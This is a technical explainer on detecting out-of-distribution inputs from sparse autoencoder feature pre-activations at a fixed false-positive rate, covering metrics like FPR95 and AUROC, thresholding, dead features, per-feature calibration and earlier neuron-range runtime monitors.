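# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from sparse-feature activations at a fixed false-positive rate

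## What is being detected, and what a false-positive rate fixes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that come from a different distribution than the data its developers prepared it for. A detector should flag these OOD inputs and accept normal data, which most papers call in-distribution (ID) data. ("Normal" here does not mean Gaussian.) A detector can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as thousands of features, and check whether those features take the values they usually take on normal data.

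Developers train and test most models on examples from a single source, and the accuracy they measure holds only for new inputs from that source. After release, nobody controls which inputs the model receives. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Without a detector, the classifier labels each selfie as a dish, because all its categories are foods. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) gives autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as settings where inputs often differ from the training data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so the model's own confidence is a poor warning.

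### Semantic and covariate shift, near and far

Inputs can differ from the normal data in two ways. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a new category, such as a bicycle shown to a system that was never trained on bicycles. In covariate shift, the categories stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a camera system trained on daytime images is used at night. Both examples come from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024).

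Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should raise an alarm. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as still a photograph of a dog, which a good detector should accept. Karmacharya and colleagues count artificially corrupted photographs as OOD and credit their detector for catching them. The disagreement is about which inputs the operator has decided to accept, and that decision can determine whether the same detector looks good or poor.

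A second distinction is between near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the normal data, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as airplanes, birds and trucks. If CIFAR-10 is the normal data, photographs of apples and bottles from its sister collection CIFAR-100 are near-OOD, and images of handwritten digits are far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) classifies datasets with only a semantic shift as near-OOD and datasets that add a large covariate shift as far-OOD. That rule is hard to apply to ImageNet because its thousand categories cover such a wide range of things. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave up on sorting by meaning and sorted the OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. So on ImageNet, the finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect is partly a result of how the datasets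 were sorted.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called dense activations because nearly all of them are non-zero. They are hard to interpret because a single number usually helps represent many unrelated things. An SAE converts this list into a much longer one with only a few non-zero entries, then approximates the original list from those few. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this design makes sense because a dataset may span a great many concepts, while any one sentence or image contains only a handful.

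With the sizes that Oh and colleagues used for an image classifier, the sequence runs:

input image → classifier → 768 dense activations → 7,680 pre-activations → 7,680 features, at most 128 of them non-zero → 768 rebuilt activations

The SAE's encoder computes one number, called a pre-activation, for each feature in its dictionary. A thresholding step then sets the small values to zero. This SAE uses TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values (here 128). Other SAEs use ReLU, which zeroes negative values, or JumpReLU, which zeroes values below a learned cutoff. The decoder rebuilds the dense activations from the remaining values. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations.

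Nobody chooses which features the SAE learns, but many of them respond to something a person can name. Peng and colleagues list Arabic text and citations in scientific papers among the early examples from language models.

### Threshold, FPR, recall and AUROC

However a detector works inside, it ends with one number per input, the anomaly score, and a threshold. It flags every input whose score reaches the threshold. Two quantities describe how well this goes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. Recall is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Take five normal and five OOD inputs with invented scores, sorted from the most to the least anomalous:

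| Score | Input | Threshold 5.0 | Threshold 3.0 | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | OOD | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| 4.6 | normal | | flag | flag | flag |
| 3.8 | OOD | | flag | flag | flag |
| 3.3 | OOD | | flag | flag | flag |
| 2.9 | OOD | | | flag | flag |
| 2.4 | normal | | | | flag |
| 1.6 | OOD | | | | flag |
| 1.3 | normal | | | | |
| 1.1 | normal | | | | |
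| 0.5 | normal | | | | |
| **FPR** | | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| **Recall** | | 20% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the FPR. Lowering it from 3.0 to 2.5 catches one more OOD input and flags no additional normal ones, so an operator who accepts a 20% FPR should prefer 2.5 to 3.0. An operator who tolerates no false alarms must set the threshold above 4.6, the score of the highest-scoring normal input. Recall then drops to one in five, even though the other four normal inputs score low.

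AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Of the 25 such pairs in the table, the OOD input scores higher in 20. The OOD input at 5.2 scores higher than all five normal inputs, those at 3.8, 3.3 and 2.9 score higher than four each, and the one at 1.6 scores higher than three. The AUROC is therefore 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

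AUROC averages over every FPR, including rates no operator would accept, so it can rank detectors differently from a comparison at one fixed threshold. Oh and colleagues compared their SAE detector with RMDS, an older method that measures distances between dense activations. RMDS had a slightly higher AUROC on average (87.60% against 87.26%), but the SAE detector had a lower, and therefore better, FPR95 (40.96% against 43.40%).

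### The trap in FPR95

FPR95 is the most common fixed-threshold figure in the OOD literature, and its name misleads. The letters stand for the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, and everything depends on which class counts as positive. Most papers that report it give that role to the normal inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) spells the convention out: a true positive is a normal input that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that slip through when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. Accepting 95% of normal inputs means flagging 5% of them, so in the terms defined above

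FPR95 = 1 − recall at a 5% FPR.

Karmacharya and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 26.4% for their detector on a vision transformer, an image classifier, over eight datasets with semantic shift. FPR95 here is the share of OOD inputs the detector misses when it flags 5% of normal inputs, so it catches about 74% of OOD inputs on average. Results vary widely by dataset. FPR95 is 3.5% on handwritten digits, a recall of 96.5%, but 83.8% on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD dataset for ImageNet, where recall is only about 16%. Oh and colleagues' results show a similar gap, with recall near 75% on far-OOD datasets and near 35% on near-OOD ones. Both detectors score features after TopK has zeroed most of them, so neither result shows how well a detector would perform using pre-activations.

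Some papers use the opposite convention. Zhang and colleagues count the OOD inputs as the positives, which makes FPR95 the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. The ten scores above show how far apart the two readings can lie. If 100% takes the place of 95%, a threshold that accepts every normal input misses 80% of the OOD inputs, while a threshold that catches every OOD input flags 40% of the normal ones. Either number could go by the name "FPR100". (AUROC escapes the problem, since swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.)

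According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two conventions without explanation. The OpenOOD benchmark also switched. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), treated normal inputs as positives, while version 1.5 treats out-of-distribution inputs as positives. This change affects how to interpret the figures just given. Oh and colleagues ran their tests within version 1.5, and Karmacharya and colleagues took their baseline methods from it, yet both papers define FPR95 with normal inputs as positives. The recall values here follow the papers' own definitions. If the evaluation code instead followed the text of version 1.5, the same percentages would be false-alarm rates at 95% recall.

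### Why the FPR comes first

OOD inputs are usually rare, and when they are rare the FPR decides whether anyone can use the alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is OOD and a detector has a 1% FPR and 80% recall, which sounds respectable. Out of a million inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal inputs, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 80 alarms in 10,079 are real, or 0.8%. In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, *r* the recall and α the FPR,

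share of alarms that are real = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)α).

When π is tiny the second term in the denominator dominates, and better recall does little to help:

| FPR | Recall | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 74 | 49,995 | 0.15% |
| 1% | 80% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
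| 0.1% | 40% | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 40 | 100 | 29% |

Even with perfect recall, a 1% FPR produces about 100 false alarms for every OOD input detected. Reducing recall from 80% to 40% is worthwhile here if it lowers the FPR tenfold. The first row uses the operating point behind the 26.4% figure. At its 5% FPR, a reviewer would open about 677 flagged inputs to find one that is OOD. A detector for rare inputs needs an FPR far below the one at which most of the literature measures recall.

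Fixing the FPR first is also practical because an operator can estimate it from normal data alone, which is the data they have. Recall depends on which OOD inputs will turn up, and any set collected in advance is a guess. Tuning a detector on the same OOD examples later used to test it inflates its measured performance, and Zhang and colleagues list this practice among the field's recurring errors.

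A threshold set to flag 1% of normal inputs will keep flagging 1% only if later normal inputs resemble the ones used to set it. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and resampled ImageNet pictures to the normal side of their test, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%. The detectors tended to flag these pictures, which would cause more false alarms in deployment.

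### The detector, step by step

A detector that works on pre-activations and holds the FPR at a chosen level has four steps.

1. It runs the input through the model and the SAE's encoder and records the pre-activation of every feature, before ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK sets any value to zero.
2. It compares each pre-activation with the values that the same feature took on a calibration set, meaning held-out normal data that played no part in training the SAE. The result is one number per feature for how unusual the value is.
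3. It pools these thousands of numbers into a single anomaly score. Where the model reads text token by token, or where several layers have SAEs of their own, it pools over those too.
4. It flags the input if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator has set from the scores of held-out normal data so that only the chosen share of them would reach it.

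## The pre-activation of a single feature

Each feature of an SAE has an encoder direction, a vector with as many entries as there are dense activations. The pre-activation measures how strongly the dense activations point that way. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write it for feature *i* as

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*₀) + *b*ᵢ

where *x* is the vector of dense activations, *w*ᵢ the feature's encoder direction, *b*ᵢ the feature's own bias, and *b*₀ a vector that the SAE subtracts from every input. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite ways.

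*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) leaves *b*₀ out of the encoder. This makes no difference to a detector, because multiplying out the formula shows that *b*₀ only shifts each feature's value by a constant, which cancels when the detector compares that value with the feature's values on normal data.

### What ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK discard

The thresholding step then decides which pre-activations survive. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, set out the three common choices side by side. In slightly simplified notation they are:

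- ReLU(*z*ᵢ) = *z*ᵢ if *z*ᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise.
- JumpReLU(*z*ᵢ) = *z*ᵢ if *z*ᵢ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise. The cutoff θ is positive, and the SAE usually learns one for each feature.
- TopK(*z*ᵢ) = *z*ᵢ if *z*ᵢ is positive and among the *k* largest pre-activations for this input, and 0 otherwise.

Take an invented SAE with two dense activations and six features. Let *b*₀ be zero, every bias −0.4, every JumpReLU cutoff 1.0, and *k* = 3. For the dense activations (2.0, 0.5), feature D has the pre-activation 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. The full result is:

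| Feature | Encoder direction | Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| E | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU discards only the negative values. JumpReLU also discards C and D, although D misses the cutoff by only 0.1. TopK discards C but keeps D, which ranks third. A real SAE discards far more. With the sizes Oh and colleagues used, TopK zeroes at least 7,552 of the 7,680 features on every input.

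Under TopK, a feature's output depends on the pre-activations of all the features, whereas under ReLU and JumpReLU it depends only on its own. If the dense activations in the example change to (2.9, 1.7), D's pre-activation stays at 0.9, because the change is at right angles to D's direction, but C's rises from 0.1 to 1.3. C now ranks third and D fourth, so TopK sets D to zero. A detector that scores TopK outputs would register the loss of D, even though the only relevant change was in C.

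Pre-activations do not have this problem, because the encoder computes each one separately. Those of A and B are still correlated, because the two features' directions overlap. Bussmann and colleagues remove the dependence in another way. During training, their BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs. After training, it applies a single fixed JumpReLU cutoff to all features. The number of active features can then vary by input, and in their tests it ranged from one to more than 80.

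### What the discarded values could show

Thresholding partly or wholly hides three changes in a feature's pre-activation. One is a rise that stays below the cutoff. If D is normally near −0.4 and an unfamiliar input raises it to 0.9, JumpReLU returns zero both times. A rise of this size in one feature would be weak evidence that the input is out of distribution, but similar rises in many features at once might be strong evidence.

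A feature's pre-activation can also fall far below its usual value. Suppose F's pre-activation averages −0.4 on normal data, with a standard deviation of 1. On the second input above, it is about −3.7, more than three standard deviations below the mean. All three functions return zero for both values.

In the last case, a feature that is usually active on a certain kind of input has weakened, as Oh and colleagues observed for class features in OOD images. Thresholding hides less information here. If the feature stays above the cutoff, the detector still receives its reduced value. If it drops below, the detector receives a zero where the value is usually positive, but cannot distinguish a pre-activation just below the cutoff from one far below it.

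It is debatable whether a strongly negative pre-activation means anything. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual activation functions discard half of each axis of meaning. They trained SAEs that keep the values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, and show one feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs on eight combinations of model and dataset. The version with both a positive and a negative cutoff had the best average reconstruction in all eight, and its features were the easiest to tell apart. But keeping negative values did not always improve reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B activations from Wikipedia text, Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK reconstructed 88.1% of the variance, compared with 88.7% for plain TopK.

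In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) found that about 4% to 77% of the features in their two-sided SAEs were active enough to measure on both sides, depending on the model and the location within it. But a blinded audit rarely found that a feature's two sides represented opposites anyone could name. Changing a single feature's value still affected the model in both directions, so the sign can have an effect even where it has no obvious meaning.

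All these SAEs learned to use negative values because their decoders received them. An ordinary SAE's decoder never receives negative values, so training barely constrains how far below the cutoff an inactive feature's pre-activation lies. A very low pre-activation can still be unusual, and so useful to a detector, but we should not expect it to represent the opposite of the feature's label.

### Lost features

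In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built 200 chains of phrases, each starting from a bare noun and gaining up to five adjectives. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which features were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that were active on the bare noun, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer.

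Bolik and colleagues then applied the same SAE to the activations of the preceding layers to check whether the lost features had been active earlier in the network. In Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active earlier. For these features, they looked at the pre-activation on the noun at the layer where the loss occurred. Around 80% were near zero, between −θ and θ, where θ is the JumpReLU cutoff, and only a few were below −θ, so most of the features had faded and were not strongly opposed to the new activations.

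The 80% figure applies only to that model. The study also covered four larger Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, along with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 Small. The other Gemma models and Llama behaved in broadly the same way. In Mistral, almost all the lost features that had previously been active were negative, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

The choice of SAE may explain some of this disagreement. Mistral's SAE uses plain ReLU, so an inactive feature has a pre-activation of zero or less. Bolik and colleagues set θ at 0.1, so the near-zero class covers only the narrow range between −0.1 and 0, and everything lower counts as negative. GPT-2's SAE uses TopK, so a feature can have a clearly positive pre-activation and still be inactive because it ranks too low, in which case it belongs to neither class.

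For a detector that compares sets of active features, the loss rates are the more troubling result. Adding one adjective can remove a large part of the noun's active set, even in a phrase like "yellow shovel" that no operator would call OOD, so the threshold has to allow for that much turnover on normal data. Pre-activations change more gradually, which is a reason to prefer them, but the near-zero band is too coarse to prove the advantage. A feature that drops from 5θ to 0 lands in the same band as one that drops from 1.1θ to 0.9θ, so the 80% does not mean that most lost features narrowly missed the cutoff. The study also did not include OOD inputs.

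### Dead features

Some features are inactive on every input. Researchers call them dead, and Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many of them to the average of the dense activations. Before training starts, the biases are zero and the pre-activation splits into two parts:

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · μ + *w*ᵢ · (*x* − μ)

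Here μ is the mean of the dense activations over all inputs. The first term is a constant shift, and the second varies with the input. Suppose one dense activation is always close to 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that activation receives about +10 on every input and always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the feature receives about −10 and never rises above zero on ordinary inputs.

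Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the varying part is Gaussian, the share of features that ReLU leaves dead at the start of training is

Φ(−*C*/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and *C* is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. This gives 1.7% at γ = 2, 30% at γ = 8 and 39% at γ = 15. The limit is 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. TopK does more damage. When γ is very large, the few features best aligned with the mean take the top places on every input, and with *k* = 64 and 8,192 features the dead share approaches 99.2%.

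The team tested the formula on 454 model-layer combinations, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features at the start of training was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. The formula predicted too many dead features on some layers because real activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so an occasional extreme input activates a feature that was predicted to stay below zero.

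Training repairs the problem slowly, because a feature with a permanently negative pre-activation can recover only as *b*₀ moves towards μ, and this takes longer when the mean is larger. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million training steps. Mean-centring sets *b*₀ to the mean before training begins, which removes the shift at once. At the start of training, it cut the share of dead features from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. The genomic model Evo1 was the one exception at the layers the team chose as representative. After centring, 73% of its features were still dead at the start of training, because four of its 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance and few features pointed along them. Rescaling the components to equal variance solved this.

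A dead feature's thresholded activation is always zero on normal data, but its pre-activation still varies. Subtracting the feature's average pre-activation on normal data cancels the shift *w*ᵢ · μ. If a vector entry that is always near 1,000 on normal data falls to 900 on an OOD input, the pre-activation of a feature with weight −0.01 on that entry rises from −10 to −9. ReLU outputs zero in both cases, but a detector that uses pre-activations can register the change.

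A drawback of using pre-activations is that those of dead features correspond to no learned concept. A feature that has never fired has received no training signal for its encoder direction, so that direction is still essentially its random initial one, and the pre-activation is a random mixture of the dense activations. When 70% of the dictionary is dead, most of the values in a pre-activation detector are such mixtures. Mean-centring helps such a detector by allowing more features to learn a direction; the shift itself would have cancelled anyway.

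### Why pre-activations add no information

Random or learned, every pre-activation is a weighted sum of the same dense activations plus a constant. With *m* features and *d* dense activations, all of them together are

*z* = *Wx* + *c*

where row *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction *w*ᵢ. An SAE has many more features than dense activations, so *W* will normally have full rank, meaning that its rows span all *d* dimensions. In that case anyone who knows *W* and *c* can recover *x* exactly from *z*. In the invented SAE, features A and C are enough: adding 0.4 to their pre-activations of 1.6 and 0.1 gives back the dense activations 2.0 and 0.5. The other four pre-activations follow from these two, and D, for instance, always equals 0.8A − 0.6C − 0.32. At the sizes Oh and colleagues used, 768 suitably chosen pre-activations determine the remaining 6,912. They contain nothing that the dense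 activations lack.

The consequence is easiest to see with the Mahalanobis distance, a standard anomaly score that measures how far an input lies from the mean, given how much the normal data vary in each direction. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses it as a baseline on dense activations. Squared, it is

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal data. Now compute the same distance from pre-activations. Their mean is *W*μ + *c* and their covariance is *W*Σ*W*ᵀ. This matrix has no inverse when *m* exceeds *d*, since the pre-activations vary in only *d* independent directions, and the usual substitute is the pseudoinverse, written ⁺, which ignores directions without any variation. Let *B* = *W*Σ^½ and *u* = Σ^(−½)(*x* − μ). The pre-activations then differ from their mean by *Bu*, and their covariance is *BB*ᵀ, so the squared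 distance is

*u*ᵀ*B*ᵀ(*BB*ᵀ)⁺*Bu* = *u*ᵀ*u* = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

The first step holds because *B*ᵀ(*BB*ᵀ)⁺*B* is the identity matrix whenever *W* and Σ have full rank, so the distance computed from pre-activations equals the distance computed from dense activations for every input. Both detectors therefore flag the same inputs at every FPR and have the same recall.

In practice, the pre-activation and dense computations can give slightly different results, because estimates of Σ are noisy and researchers regularise them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* leaves the regularisation strength λ as a free choice. Adding λ to each diagonal entry of the pre-activations' covariance matrix is the same as adding λ(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹ to Σ in the dense computation, where one would normally add λ times the identity. Any difference in recall then comes from the regularisation,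 and one could reproduce it without computing any pre-activations.

A detector that standardises each feature separately can run into the same limit. Suppose the normal data for the invented SAE have mean zero and variance 1 in both dimensions, with no correlation. Each pre-activation then has mean −0.4 and standard deviation 1. For the input (2.0, 0.5), the six standardised values are 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 1.3, −0.8 and −1.9, and their squares sum to 12.75. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.25, exactly a third of that. The ratio is the same for every input to this SAE, so the two scores rank all inputs identically. If the directions were less evenly spread, the rankings would differ, but the sum of squares would still be a quadratic function of *x*, which a single *d* × *d* matrix can express.

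A detector can improve on a formula of this kind only if it treats each feature according to the shape of its distribution. Take a feature whose pre-activation is close to 0 on 99% of normal inputs and close to 10 on the other 1%. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. A squared standardised score makes a value of 10 look far more anomalous than a value of 5, although 1% of normal inputs produce values near 10 and none produce values near 5. A detector that stores how often each value occurs would correctly treat 5 as the more anomalous value. It could do the same with dense activations if it knew which direction to project them onto, and the SAE contributes by finding such directions.

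Thresholding is itself a nonlinear operation on single features, so the argument does not show whether pre-activations or thresholded values make the better detector. Thresholded values contain less information. In Oh and colleagues' SAE, at most 128 active features give at most 128 equations for 768 unknown dense activations, and the inactive features add only upper bounds. But if the values below the cutoff are mostly interference between overlapping directions, discarding them could improve recall at a fixed FPR.

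### Which detectors use which values

Nearly all published detectors, including that of Oh and colleagues, use feature activations after thresholding. Karmacharya and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between TopK outputs and a stored pattern, averaged over several layers. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) includes a score that counts how many additional features an input activates, which requires a cutoff for what counts as active. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) scores features by how strongly and how widely they activate across an image. It selects these features by comparing clean images with attacked ones, so it needs examples of the inputs it is meant to detect.

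The exception is a protocol by Wieciech and colleagues, which standardises pre-activations and sets thresholds at the 99th percentile of normal validation data. The values come from the gate of their SAE, the part that decides whether a feature is active. A gate pre-activation is a rescaled and shifted dot product, so the linearity argument applies to it unchanged. The paper's main benchmark measures reconstruction and dead features, not detection.

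No published experiment appears to score one SAE's features both before and after thresholding on the same normal and OOD inputs at the same FPR. The case for pre-activations therefore rests on the arguments above, while the measured recall figures come from thresholded values. A fair test would also include a detector on the dense activations, because the SAE would add nothing if the pre-activation detector only matched the Mahalanobis distance.

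## Calibrating each feature on normal data

A detector cannot compare raw pre-activations across features, because a value of 3 can be routine for one feature and unprecedented for another. Features differ partly because each has its own constant shift, *w*ᵢ · μ. Simon and colleagues calculate that when the mean μ is large, these shifts initially vary between features about γ times as much as one feature's value varies between inputs. On a layer with γ = 15, nearly the same features would therefore have the largest raw pre-activations on every input, normal or OOD.

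Training reduces these shifts, but features also differ in spread. A feature whose encoder direction aligns with a high-variance direction of the dense activations varies widely on normal data, while another hardly varies. Calibration replaces each raw value with a measure of how unusual it is for that feature.

### Four calibrations

Let *z* be a feature's pre-activation on a new input, and *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ its pre-activations on *n* calibration inputs. Four common calibrations are:

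- z-score = (*z* − mean of *v*) / (standard deviation of *v*)
- robust z-score = (*z* − median of *v*) / (1.4826 × MAD), where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of |*v*ⱼ − median of *v*|
- range check: flag the feature if *z* < min(*v*) or *z* > max(*v*)
- empirical p-value = (1 + number of *v*ⱼ at least as extreme as *z*) / (*n* + 1)

A common rule accepts z-scores between −3 and 3. This interval contains about 99.7% of values if they are Gaussian (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*). The robust z-score can be interpreted the same way, because the factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation on Gaussian data, but a few extreme calibration values barely change the robust score.

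Neither the range check nor the empirical p-value requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The range check gives only a yes or a no, while the p-value gives a graded score to values inside the range. The added 1 counts the new value itself and prevents a p-value of zero, which would lead to rejection at every significance level, as Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*.

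Suppose a feature has these ten calibration values:

−1.5, −1.1, −0.9, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, 0.0, 0.1, 2.5

Their mean is −0.3 and their standard deviation 1.1. The median is −0.5 and the MAD 0.45, which gives a robust scale of 0.67. Four possible new values then score as follows:

| New value | z-score | Robust z-score | Range check | Upper-tail p | Lower-tail p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
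| 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 | inside | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 | above | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 8.5 | 8.0 | 13.5 | above | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| −2.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 | below | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The calibrations give different results for an activation of 1.9. Its z-score is unremarkable only because a single value, 2.5, inflates the standard deviation, which would otherwise be 0.52. Its robust z-score is large. It passes the range check because one normal input had a higher activation.

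The values 3.0 and 8.5 both exceed all ten calibration values, so both get a p-value of 1/11, the lowest that ten values allow. Their z-scores differ, but converting a z-score of 8.0 into a probability requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and ten values are too few to check that assumption.

These formulas suit pre-activations better than thresholded values. If a feature is active on fewer than half of the calibration inputs, as nearly every SAE feature is, the median and MAD of its thresholded values are both zero, so computing its robust z-score would require dividing by zero.

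### One tail or two

An upper-tail test detects only unusually high values, which suits a concept that appears where it does not belong. A lower-tail test detects unusually low values, such as those of a class feature that has weakened. A two-sided test detects both. It doubles the smaller of the two p-values and caps the result at 1, or takes the absolute value when the scores are z-scores.

Haroush and colleagues calibrated the channels of image classifiers, which are groups of neurons that apply one filter across the image. They chose two-sided p-values because outliers can appear in either tail. This lowers the resolution, since the lowest possible p-value doubles from 1/(*n* + 1) to 2/(*n* + 1).

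The paper's formula adds 1 when computing the lower-tail share, then subtracts that share from 1 to get the upper-tail share. For a value above all the calibration values, this gives an upper-tail share of exactly zero, which the added 1 was meant to prevent. Anyone reusing the formula can avoid this by counting each tail directly, as in the table.

### Range monitors and activation coverage

Per-neuron calibration is older than SAEs. Software testers used it to measure how much of a network's possible behaviour a set of test inputs exercises. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) describes several of their measures. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of neurons that the test inputs push below their lowest known value or above their highest. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only those pushed above the highest.

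Runtime monitors check one input at a time against similar records while the network is in use. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records only whether each neuron is on or off. For each class, it stores every on-off pattern that a late layer produced for correctly classified training images. It warns when a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

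The monitor necessarily accepts every image used to build its store of patterns. On validation images, which were also normal data, requiring an exact match flagged 7.66% of handwritten digits. It flagged 32.92% of images in a traffic-sign test, where the monitor covered only the stop-sign class and checked 21 neurons. Accepting patterns that differed from a stored one in up to two neurons cut the rate for digits to 0.6%, and allowing up to three differences cut the rate for traffic signs to 4.58%. The monitor was meant to catch the classifier's mistakes, and with three differences allowed, 54.54% of the flagged traffic-sign images were misclassified.

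Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, stored each neuron's minimum and maximum values. These ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects an input if any neuron's value falls outside its range. To avoid covering regions with no data, they split each class into clusters and gave each cluster its own box.

This monitor also never rejects an input used to build it, but it gave false warnings on test images. The warnings disappeared when the team added the test images of the known classes to the boxes, and detection of unknown classes often barely changed. Widening the boxes also helped, and in a digit test with five known classes, widening them by a factor of 0.09 removed every false warning. Because the team chose that factor using the same test images, this result is weak evidence of how many false warnings the monitor would give on new ones.

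A box needs only two numbers per neuron, so it is practical for thousands of SAE features, whereas the data structure behind the 2018 monitor is limited in practice to about 200 neurons.

Later designs relaxed both ideas. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) allows the on-off cutoff to be a neuron's average value instead of zero, which would suit pre-activations that never cross zero. The 2023 tutorial describes a monitor by Hashemi and colleagues that warns only when more than a set number of neurons are out of range.

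The tutorial also covers the closest precedent for a pre-activation detector, a 2022 method that reads the values of the network's own neurons before ReLU, without an SAE. For each class, it selects the neurons whose values are always positive or always negative and stores a bound for each. It flags an input when too many of these neurons cross their bounds.

Neuron activation coverage (NAC) stores more of each neuron's distribution. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, divide a neuron's possible states into intervals and build a histogram from the training data. A state *s* of neuron *i* then gets the coverage score

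min(κᵢ(*s*), *r*) / *r*

where κᵢ(*s*) is the histogram's density at *s* and *r* is a cap. States at least as common as *r* score 1 and states never seen score 0. The detector averages the scores over neurons, adds up the layers and flags inputs with a low total.

For the earlier feature whose values cluster near 0 and 10, NAC would give 5 a higher anomaly score than 10, but none of the four calibrations would.

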